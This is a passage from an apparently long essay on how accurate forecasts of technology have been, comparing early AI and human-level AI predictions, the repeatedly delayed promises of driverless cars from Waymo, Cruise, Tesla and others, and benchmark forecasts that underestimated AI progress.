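| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but it gives no support to the claim that everyone forecasts alike.

The cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years remains after the correction, because it appears in the whole set regardless of how the set is divided. One cynical explanation is that researchers choose a date about 20 years away because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their current careers. AI Impacts considers the evidence for a cluster weak and has found little sign that bias causes it.

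Forecasters could also keep predicting the same wait without being biased. Suppose human-level AI depends on one discovery, and researchers have a 3.4% chance of making it in any given year. The median wait is then 20 years. If they still haven't made it a decade later, the median wait is still 20 years, so an honest forecaster will give the same answer again. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through steady work, which people can predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. As an example of the second kind, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics. They thought nobody could sensibly estimate when it would be solved.

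### Forecasts within one's own lifetime

Another popular suspicion is that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people could copy their minds into computers, and found that each date fell around the forecaster's 70th birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that Kelly heard this second-hand and that nobody kept the data.

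Forecasts of human-level AI do not fit the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict a technology will arrive just before they are expected to die. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the life expectancy of the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In a simpler test, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait, although the law implies that older people would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. The law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, since that could save the forecaster's life and human-level AI would not obviously do so.

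### Optimists who become experts

Forecasts differ more by the forecaster's field than by age. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median forecast from people working on general AI is about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers, who give earlier dates than outsiders. We would expect this order if optimists about a field are more likely to join it.

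The optimistic groups also supply most of the forecasts. In AI Impacts' version of the database, 13 of the statements made since 2000 came from researchers on general AI, 16 from other AI researchers, and 12 from everyone else.

People who work on general AI may also know more about it, so the gap does not prove bias. AI Impacts therefore treats the two decades as a probable upper limit on the effect of selection between the two groups of researchers. Adjusting a specialist's forecast by the full two decades would assume that specialists' greater knowledge explains none of the gap.

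### What the old forecasts can support

These forecasts are not fully independent of one another. Muehlhauser examined 65 of the individual predictions in the database and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. The early scientists also influenced one another. When Minsky made his 1961 forecast, he said he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The early scientists' errors are good evidence that one small group was far too optimistic, but weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. In later surveys, which began in earnest in 2016, many more AI researchers answered the same question.

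The old forecasts also don't provide a reliable correction for a present-day timeline. A computer took four times as long to beat the world chess champion as Simon and Newell predicted. The median answer in the 1972 survey was a wait of about 42 years, and 54 have now passed. That answer was too short by a factor of at most 1.3 if today's systems already have adult human intelligence, and by a larger, still growing factor if they don't.

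## Autonomous driving: what was promised and what happened

Autonomous driving is a better test of forecasters than early AI was. Executives publicly predicted when it would arrive, most of those dates have passed, and part of what they promised now exists. People in San Francisco and Phoenix can pay for a ride in a car with no driver, so the length of the delay can be calculated.

Whether the forecasts came true depends heavily on the milestone. A company can demonstrate a car that drives itself on a route its engineers have chosen. Running a driverless service for the public in one city is much harder, and running one in many cities is harder still. Replacing most human driving would be a far larger change. Forecasters used the phrase "self-driving cars" for all of these, so people can still argue about whether they have arrived.

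### The desert races and Google's project

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. To speed up the work, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for an autonomous vehicle that could complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started in March 2004. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after less than eight miles.

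DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. This time five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's vehicle won. In November 2007 DARPA held its Urban Challenge on the streets of a disused air force base. The cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles, and six teams finished.

Optimism was reasonable after this progress. General Motors, which had sponsored the winner of the Urban Challenge, said in January 2008 that it expected to have driverless cars on the road by about 2018.

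Google started its own project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to drive ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, without human intervention. The team did it in less than two years. This was still a demonstration, because the engineers could repeat a route until the car completed it once without help, whereas a taxi has to complete every trip.

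### Dates from the boom years

In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars at Google's headquarters, Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience them, which meant by September 2017. In April 2017 Waymo, as Google had renamed the project, began offering rides to volunteers from the public around Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel in case something went wrong. Brin's forecast was correct if those rides count, but three years too early if he meant cars without a driver.

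Most of the later promises are easier to grade:

| Who | When | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | January 2008 | Driverless cars on the road | About 2018 | Waymo opened the first public driverless service in October 2020 |
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people | September 2017 | April 2017 with a safety driver, October 2020 without |
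| Nissan | August 2013 | Several autonomous models at realistic prices | 2020 | Driver assistance only |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About December 2017 | Not yet in customers' cars |
| BMW | July 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Not delivered |
| Ford | August 2016 | A mass-produced robotaxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford gave up, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
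| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | September 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | A small night-time service in San Francisco from February 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Baidu | November 2021 | Robotaxis in 65 cities | 2025 | 22 cities at the end of October 2025 |

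The misses in the table are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because they are not independent. BMW, Ford and Lyft made their promises within twelve weeks of one another in 2016, when car companies were afraid of falling behind. The forecasters were also executives with shares or cars to sell, and the table leaves out anyone who made a cautious forecast.

Musk's record is harder to excuse because he has missed so many of his own dates. In December 2015 he said that complete autonomy was about two years away. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. In April 2019 he expected over a million robotaxis the following year, subject to regulators' approval. In July 2025 he thought Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half of the US population by the end of the year.

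He can't easily excuse his forecast by saying that a discovery might come at any time, as people who always put human-level AI about 20 years away can. If the median wait was two years in December 2015 and the yearly chance of success stayed constant, the probability of still waiting eleven years later is one half to the power of 5.5, or about 2%.

Companies also placed orders that fitted the forecasts. On 31 May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans for its driverless fleet. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025) that the news excited him because he believed large-scale commercial use was close. Two months earlier Waymo had announced a similar deal for up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it said could provide about a million trips a day. Both deals said "up to", so the figures were options and not strictly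 forecasts. Still, Waymo's entire driverless fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), or 7% of the minivan order alone.

### Driverless rides begin, and Cruise closes

In October 2015 a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel. A driverless service open to the public took another five years. Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. In October 2020 it opened a service without safety drivers to anyone in part of the Phoenix suburbs, and in June 2024 it did the same in San Francisco, after a long period with a waiting list.

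Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, was Waymo's main American rival. In August 2023 California regulators allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

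California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Three years earlier, the company had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

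Cruise's service launched a little over two years later than promised and no longer exists. A tally that recorded only when services first launched would still count it as a promise kept late.

Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 by March 2026, when it operated in ten US cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. It had added seven of those cities within the previous year. A forecaster would have guessed much slower growth after 2024 from the four years Waymo took to get from Phoenix to an open service in San Francisco.

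### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

By late October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week and aims to reach a million by the end of the year. Waymo had already reached 500,000 in March, so it will probably miss that target.

Waymo is also behind on its other plan for 2026. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it raised $16 billion to help expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By the end of October it had added about nine.

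Waymo's figures for California are more exact because it has to report its rides there to a regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Its cars carried no passenger for almost half of the miles they drove in California that quarter. Remote staff also had to help a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides, so a "driverless" car has nobody in the driver's seat but still needs some help from people elsewhere.

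A company can reach a milestone and then lose it, as Waymo did with freeway driving. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts that the company began running robotaxis on Californian freeways in November 2025. Waymo paused the service in May 2026 because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, and started again in July. On 11 November the DMV banned it from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

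Shepardson reports in *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由* that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since 1 October. On 9 November, three cars drove into a lane that workers had closed with cones, three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could drive to reduce this risk. The company has recalled its whole fleet to fix the fault but still offers rides on ordinary streets.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees riding along as monitors. Musk said all the monitors would be gone by the end of the year. That took until about August 2026, when a volunteer-run tracker recorded 170 rides in Austin over two weeks and found no monitor on any of them, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). The delay of about eight months was shorter than usual for Musk, but he was forecasting only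 a few months ahead.

Musk promised that Tesla's driverless service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. The service is still confined to Texas and Florida, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Those states have about a sixth of the US population, and Tesla covers only parts of some of their cities.

Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). Tesla did have more vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas on 17 November, with 1,507 against Waymo's 1,321. But Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet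 just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying passengers, so distance driven is a more useful comparison.

The December 2015 promise was about the cars Tesla sells to customers. Tesla now says it may let these cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its own taxi network and in areas where its robotaxis already operate. UA.News also reports that Tesla has told owners of cars with an older computer that their hardware cannot support unsupervised driving.

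Baidu's Apollo Go, the biggest of several large operators in China, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026, according to Baidu (2026). These include places such as London, where it is only testing, with safety operators on board. Baidu did not publish a ride count for the third quarter, but it announced in July that Apollo Go gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter (Baidu, 2026), which works out at about 246,000 a week. In the third quarter, Apollo Go's cars drove 34 million kilometres (21 million miles), while Waymo's drove 33 million miles in California alone.

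Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each have over 2,000 robotaxis. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports 2,768 at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Together, the two fleets are larger than Waymo's, which an account limited to the United States would miss.

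### How late each milestone was

Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait puts these promises on the same scale as the overruns of theses and power stations:

| Milestone | Forecast | Forecast wait | Reached | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service in one US city | Brin, September 2012 | 5 years | October 2020 | 8 years | 1.6 |
| General Motors' own driverless service | General Motors, November 2017 | 2.1 years | February 2022 | 4.2 years | 2.0 |
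| Driverless service in ten US cities | Zimmer, September 2016 | 5 years | March 2026 | 9.5 years | 1.9 |
| Complete autonomy in customers' Teslas | Musk, December 2015 | 2 years | Not yet | Over 11 years | Over 5.5 |

Some of these comparisons are generous to the forecasters. General Motors had promised a launch at scale, but Cruise opened with a small number of cars. Zimmer wrote that autonomous fleets would quickly become widespread and would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. The table covers only the first of these predictions and measures it by service in ten cities, a threshold he did not mention. It also counts Waymo's tenth city from the day the first riders got access. In Dallas, for example, people had to join an interest list from February 2026 until August, when Waymo opened the service to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

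With those allowances, the milestones companies have reached took 1.6 to 2 times as long as forecast. The Waterloo students' theses overran by a similar or somewhat smaller factor, while the chess milestone took four times as long as Simon forecast.

The milestones with the longest delays have yet to arrive, though, so a factor of 1.6 to 2 does not apply to every forecast about driving.

Replacing most human driving is the clearest example. Zimmer also predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025, but that has not happened. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or some 375 million in an average hour, which is more than Waymo has driven autonomously in its entire history. Waymo is small even among ride-hailing companies. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, by Hong's account, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips.

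This fraction could rise quickly, as Waymo's rides did between 2024 and 2026. If it grew tenfold every two years, it would go from a hundredth of a percent of American driving to more than half in less than a decade. But nobody has shown that such growth can last, and Waymo's recent figures from California suggest that its growth has already slowed.

### Forecasters who expected slow progress

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and used to run MIT's AI laboratory, thought the industry's dates were absurd. On 1 January 2018 he published on his blog a long list of dated predictions that he intended to grade every year. For most of the driving predictions, he gave a year before which the event would not happen.

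Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. If the suburbs count as part of a major city, Brooks was wrong by three months; otherwise he was right. He expected such services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached ten in early 2026. He also expected people to drive the same cars when they weren't running as driverless taxis, which is not how Waymo works, but he predicted when the technology would spread far more accurately than Zimmer did.

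Brooks was much too pessimistic in another prediction. He thought a driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a restricted part of one major US city, would not exist before 2032. Waymo has offered this to everyone in San Francisco since June 2024, with no fixed stops, though its app sometimes asks riders to walk to a nearby kerb. Brooks expected the wait to be at least 14 years, more than twice the six and a half it took. Brin, Zimmer and General Motors made errors of about the same size in the opposite direction.

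Brooks also chose a format that protects a sceptic. A "no earlier than" date can fail only if the technology comes too soon, so no delay could show that he was too optimistic. Someone who answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question would look right for decades, even with no knowledge of cars. Brooks did give both an earliest and a latest date for one prediction, that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. His prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in half of the 100 largest US cities before 2028 is also still open, and with Waymo in 15 metropolitan areas it looks fairly safe.

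Other sceptics' forecasts are harder to grade. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions, might not arrive until 2075. No company offers such a car today, but one could still arrive decades before 2075.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project for several years, told an audience in March 2015 that his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy would not need one. In March 2016 he said instead that the technology might be three years away or thirty, depending on the place, and that it would come first to places with good weather and wide roads. Waymo's first driverless service opened in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix four and a half years after that. Its northernmost service area is now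 Denver, according to Texas Public Radio, and much of the snowier part of the country still has no service.

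## Autonomous driving: why it took longer, and how far the comparison with AI holds

The executives who promised driverless taxis by about 2020 had seen cars drive well, but they underestimated how much work it would take to get from a car that usually drives well to one that a company can send out with nobody in it. Only some of that work has a close parallel in AI research.

### Rare situations and the march of nines

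Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the drive was perfect and that he thought the technology was very close. But nearly all driving is routine, so a car can give a flawless demonstration while lacking much of what it needs for the rest.

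Waymo's cars still have trouble with rare situations. Besides the freeway construction zones that led to this November's ban, CBS News lists flooded streets, which made Waymo pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May, and a power cut in San Francisco that stopped its cars. Even known problems can take time to fix. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights, and said it had already updated the software in all of them. Most of the recorded violations happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026.

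Karpathy calls the work that follows a good demonstration a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, at 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. In his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the last:

**work = k × log₁₀(1 ÷ failure rate)**

Here k is the work needed for one nine. Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

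Suppose a prototype needs a human to take over once every 100 miles, roughly the standard of Google's early demonstration routes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles that are serious enough to report to the police, or about one every 250,000 miles. To fail that rarely, the prototype needs another 3.4 nines of reliability, which would take between six and eight and a half years at Tesla's pace. The comparison is loose because most failures don't end in a crash, and Karpathy's rule is only an impression from experience. Still, it explains how an engineer who has eliminated 90% of the failures could think the job is mostly done, when that first nine is less than a third of the work.

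If Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, then the failure rate falls exponentially with work. That would mean engineers made fast progress all along, and forecasts failed because self-driving cars needed so many nines.

How reliable a self-driving system must be depends on whether a person is still in the driver's seat. A car that makes a serious mistake every few hundred miles can be a useful product if its owner is ready to take over, so Tesla has been able to sell driver assistance for years. Once the driver is removed, serious mistakes must be several orders of magnitude rarer.

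### Proving that a car is safe

A company also has to find out whether its car is good enough, and deaths are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no more dangerous than a human driver, n has to be so large that a car exactly as dangerous would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

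**(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)**

In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015.

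That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out harder versions, and did the same for injuries, which are far more common:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The car's true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
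| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

They concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Only a large fleet could produce the evidence that would make such a fleet easier to justify. Waymo has therefore expanded in stages. It still begins with closed-course trials and then tests on public roads in phases, as Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Introducing a dangerous machine this way is sensible but takes years.

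Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, by the company's count, and has since passed 275 million. By June it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet is now large enough to cover RAND's distance in about 16 months.

However, the assumption that nobody dies no longer holds. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a second death, in Dallas in August 2026. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but RAND's human death rate includes every death regardless of blame. With two deaths, the same method requires about 578 million miles. This is hard on Waymo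 because it attributes each death entirely to the Waymo, although other vehicles were involved.

Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* points out. Its case is based mainly on injuries, for which it has plenty:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
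|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, over a distance in which human drivers would have been in about 58.

These figures are Waymo's own, but insurers have checked an earlier part of the record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each reported incident and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police about it. On that measure, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports a difference of 81% for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo crashed 4% more often than human drivers, but the sample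 was small.

On city streets in good weather, Waymo is clearly safer than the drivers it replaces. The engineers did reach their target, several years after most of the promised dates. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this adjustment, its advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes distracted people and old cars without automatic braking.

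### Cost, permission and public trust

Even with reliable software, expanding a robotaxi service takes more cars. Waymo has about 4,500 cars and provides 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 110 per car. At that rate, it would need more than two million cars to provide as many trips as Uber. It would also have to charge, clean and repair them, and pay staff to help when they get stuck. Karpathy argued in October 2025 that Waymo had so few cars largely because they did not yet pay for themselves.

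Companies also need permission to operate, and they can lose it. California's ban on freeway driving will last until Waymo shows the state that it has fixed the problem. Infobae reports that officials in some of the largest American cities are reluctant to allow Waymo in because they fear traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. Members of the public have occasionally stopped the cars by placing traffic cones on them.

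California restricted Cruise and Waymo after dangerous incidents, so in both cases permission depended on reliability, although technology companies sometimes blame regulators for the delay. But some cities are reluctant to allow driverless cars because they worry about jobs, and better software won't remove that reluctance.

### Cars that collect their own training data

Optimists expected faster progress because they saw a feedback loop. Every car on the road would record difficult situations, engineers would use the recordings to improve the software, and better software would lead to more cars on the road, which would record more. This seemed to favour Tesla, whose customers were driving far more cars than Waymo could test. People now make a similar feedback argument about AI research.

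Some of this happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) finds in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. What its cars learned in one city also seems to carry over to others. In Atlanta, which Waymo added to its safety analysis only this year, its cars have 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a larger reduction than in Phoenix, where they have driven ten times as far.

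The improvement has been gradual, though. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix, with 0.58 injury crashes per million miles. Six months later it had driven a third more, and the overall rate was 0.56. Other drivers cause many of these crashes, so even perfect software could not reduce the rate to zero.

Tesla's record is worse for the argument because a large supply of data was clearly not enough. Tesla has many more recordings than Waymo, but its robotaxis have driven less than 1% as far without supervision. Tesla also chose cheaper sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Karpathy still expects Tesla's approach to win in the long run because it will be easier to expand.

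One reason follows from the march of nines. Each added nine makes failures ten times rarer, so the fleet has to drive ten times as far to find the same number. Waymo now covers about a thousand times as many miles a week as Google's test cars did between 2009 and 2015, but after gaining three nines it would find new failures no faster than the company did at the start. Engineers can partly get around this by simulating rare events, but somebody still has to fix each failure, and the first attempt may not work, as happened with the school buses.

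In terms of the waiting-time formula, forecasters of autonomous driving underestimated the remaining work, and feedback did not raise the pace enough to compensate. A forecaster who relies on feedback in AI research should therefore show how strong it is, because a feedback loop can be slow.

### The comparison with general AI

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. From 2018, Waymo took about two years to open its first driverless service and about eight to reach ten cities. If AI followed the same schedule from 2025, it would have a first limited success in 2027 and a broader one in about 2033. On this reading, the analogy implies only a delay of several years, though people often use it to dismiss short timelines.

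Karpathy uses the comparison to support his October 2025 forecast that AI agents would need about a decade of work before they could serve as employees. He expects impressive demonstrations to be followed by a long effort to raise reliability from 90% to 99%, then 99.9% and beyond. He thinks serious software is like driving in this respect, because one bad line of code can expose the personal data of millions of people. He also expects AI to have equivalents of the traffic cones people put on self-driving cars to stop them, and of the remote workers who quietly help the cars.

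The length of many AI tasks also supports the comparison. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, so long tasks require greater reliability at each step even when no single mistake is dangerous.

That calculation assumes the agent cannot correct its mistakes. A programmer can run tests, notice an error and try again, but a driver often can't. In October 2026 a Tesla in self-driving mode, with its owner at the wheel, killed a man who had walked onto a California freeway at night. Police say the car braked and swerved (Los Angeles Times, *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, 2026), but it could not undo the collision. Most mistakes in AI research waste some computing time and can be undone. The exceptions are mistakes that nobody notices, such as a faulty experiment whose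 result other researchers rely on.

Software also spreads faster than vehicles. Patel made this point to Karpathy, who agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Running another copy of an AI model takes computing power, which can be scarce, but it doesn't require building a car. A car's software also has to react within a fraction of a second on a small onboard computer, whereas a model in a data centre can be much larger and take longer to respond.

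Patel also suggested that self-driving engineers spent much of the decade getting cars to interpret their surroundings, and that today's general models already have much of this understanding. Using such a model for a new kind of job might then be more like taking a finished robotaxi to another city. Karpathy was not convinced, replying that the models still had many gaps and did not generalise as well as Patel assumed.

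Two other differences matter more for AI timelines. First, an AI company can test an automated researcher on its own computers, without passengers, a permit or public approval, and it benefits as soon as the system is useful internally. Waymo had to satisfy regulators before its cars could earn anything. Second, AI that is good at research could do some of the work of designing its successor, while a better self-driving car only supplies data for the next one. The feedback might therefore be much stronger than the feedback from driving data that disappointed Tesla's supporters.

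The analogy therefore holds better for some milestones than for others. It is a reasonable warning that automating most jobs could take longer than forecast, because employers must trust AI to work unattended and someone has to answer for its mistakes. Much of what delayed the robotaxi would not apply to a superhuman AI researcher working inside one company.

### Paul Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made forecasts about both self-driving cars and AI. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he spoke to disagreed. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lost, and Waymo reached ten cities in March 2026, nearly ten years after that April instead of a little over seven.

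In July 2023 he wrote that he would have given the bet a 30% to 40% chance if he had been more experienced. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his original 60%, because seven years is a long time and the date depended on many chance events, including the pandemic. He also gave a new median of two and a half years, or January 2026, for driverless services in ten of the 50 largest American cities. That forecast proved very close, though he had changed it from two years within a minute of posting and warned readers not to trust it much.

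His experience doesn't fully fit the usual account that the industry was too optimistic. Most of the technologists he spoke to in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. The executives who announced dates in public may have been much more optimistic than their own engineers.

In 2023, Christiano gave transformative AI by July 2033 a 30% chance, roughly the same chance that, in hindsight, he would have given driverless cars in ten cities by July 2023. He defined transformative AI as AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He did not think the failure of his bets justified a much lower estimate for AI. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on constant vigilance, so it is a poor guide to how reliable AI must be for other work. He added that driving may be as hard for a machine as science or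 engineering, in which case there is no reason to expect AI to master driving first.

He noticed one large difference between the two cases. The people building self-driving cars thought 30% was too high for their technology, while the AI researchers whose judgement he most respected thought 30% was too low for theirs. If he should have listened more to the insiders in 2016, he should now listen more to those researchers and expect shorter AI timelines, unless they entered the field because they were already optimistic about it.

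## Forecasts that proved too slow: benchmarks, the mathematics olympiad and biological anchors

Many forecasts of AI made since 2020 have underestimated the pace of progress, whereas driverless taxis came later than their makers had promised. The forecasts that were too slow include those from professional forecasters, AI researchers and the best-known model of AI timelines. Most of these errors concern abilities that a test can measure, so how much they matter depends on how well tests predict useful work.

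### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The platform Hypermind recruited professional forecasters, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

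Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

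The forecasters had given whole probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU lay far out in the tails.

The MATH error looks worse partly by luck, because Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too optimistic. The longer forecasts are harder to excuse. The same people expected a score just above 50% in June 2025, almost four years after they made the forecast, but it came in less than eleven months. Steinhardt had thought their 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

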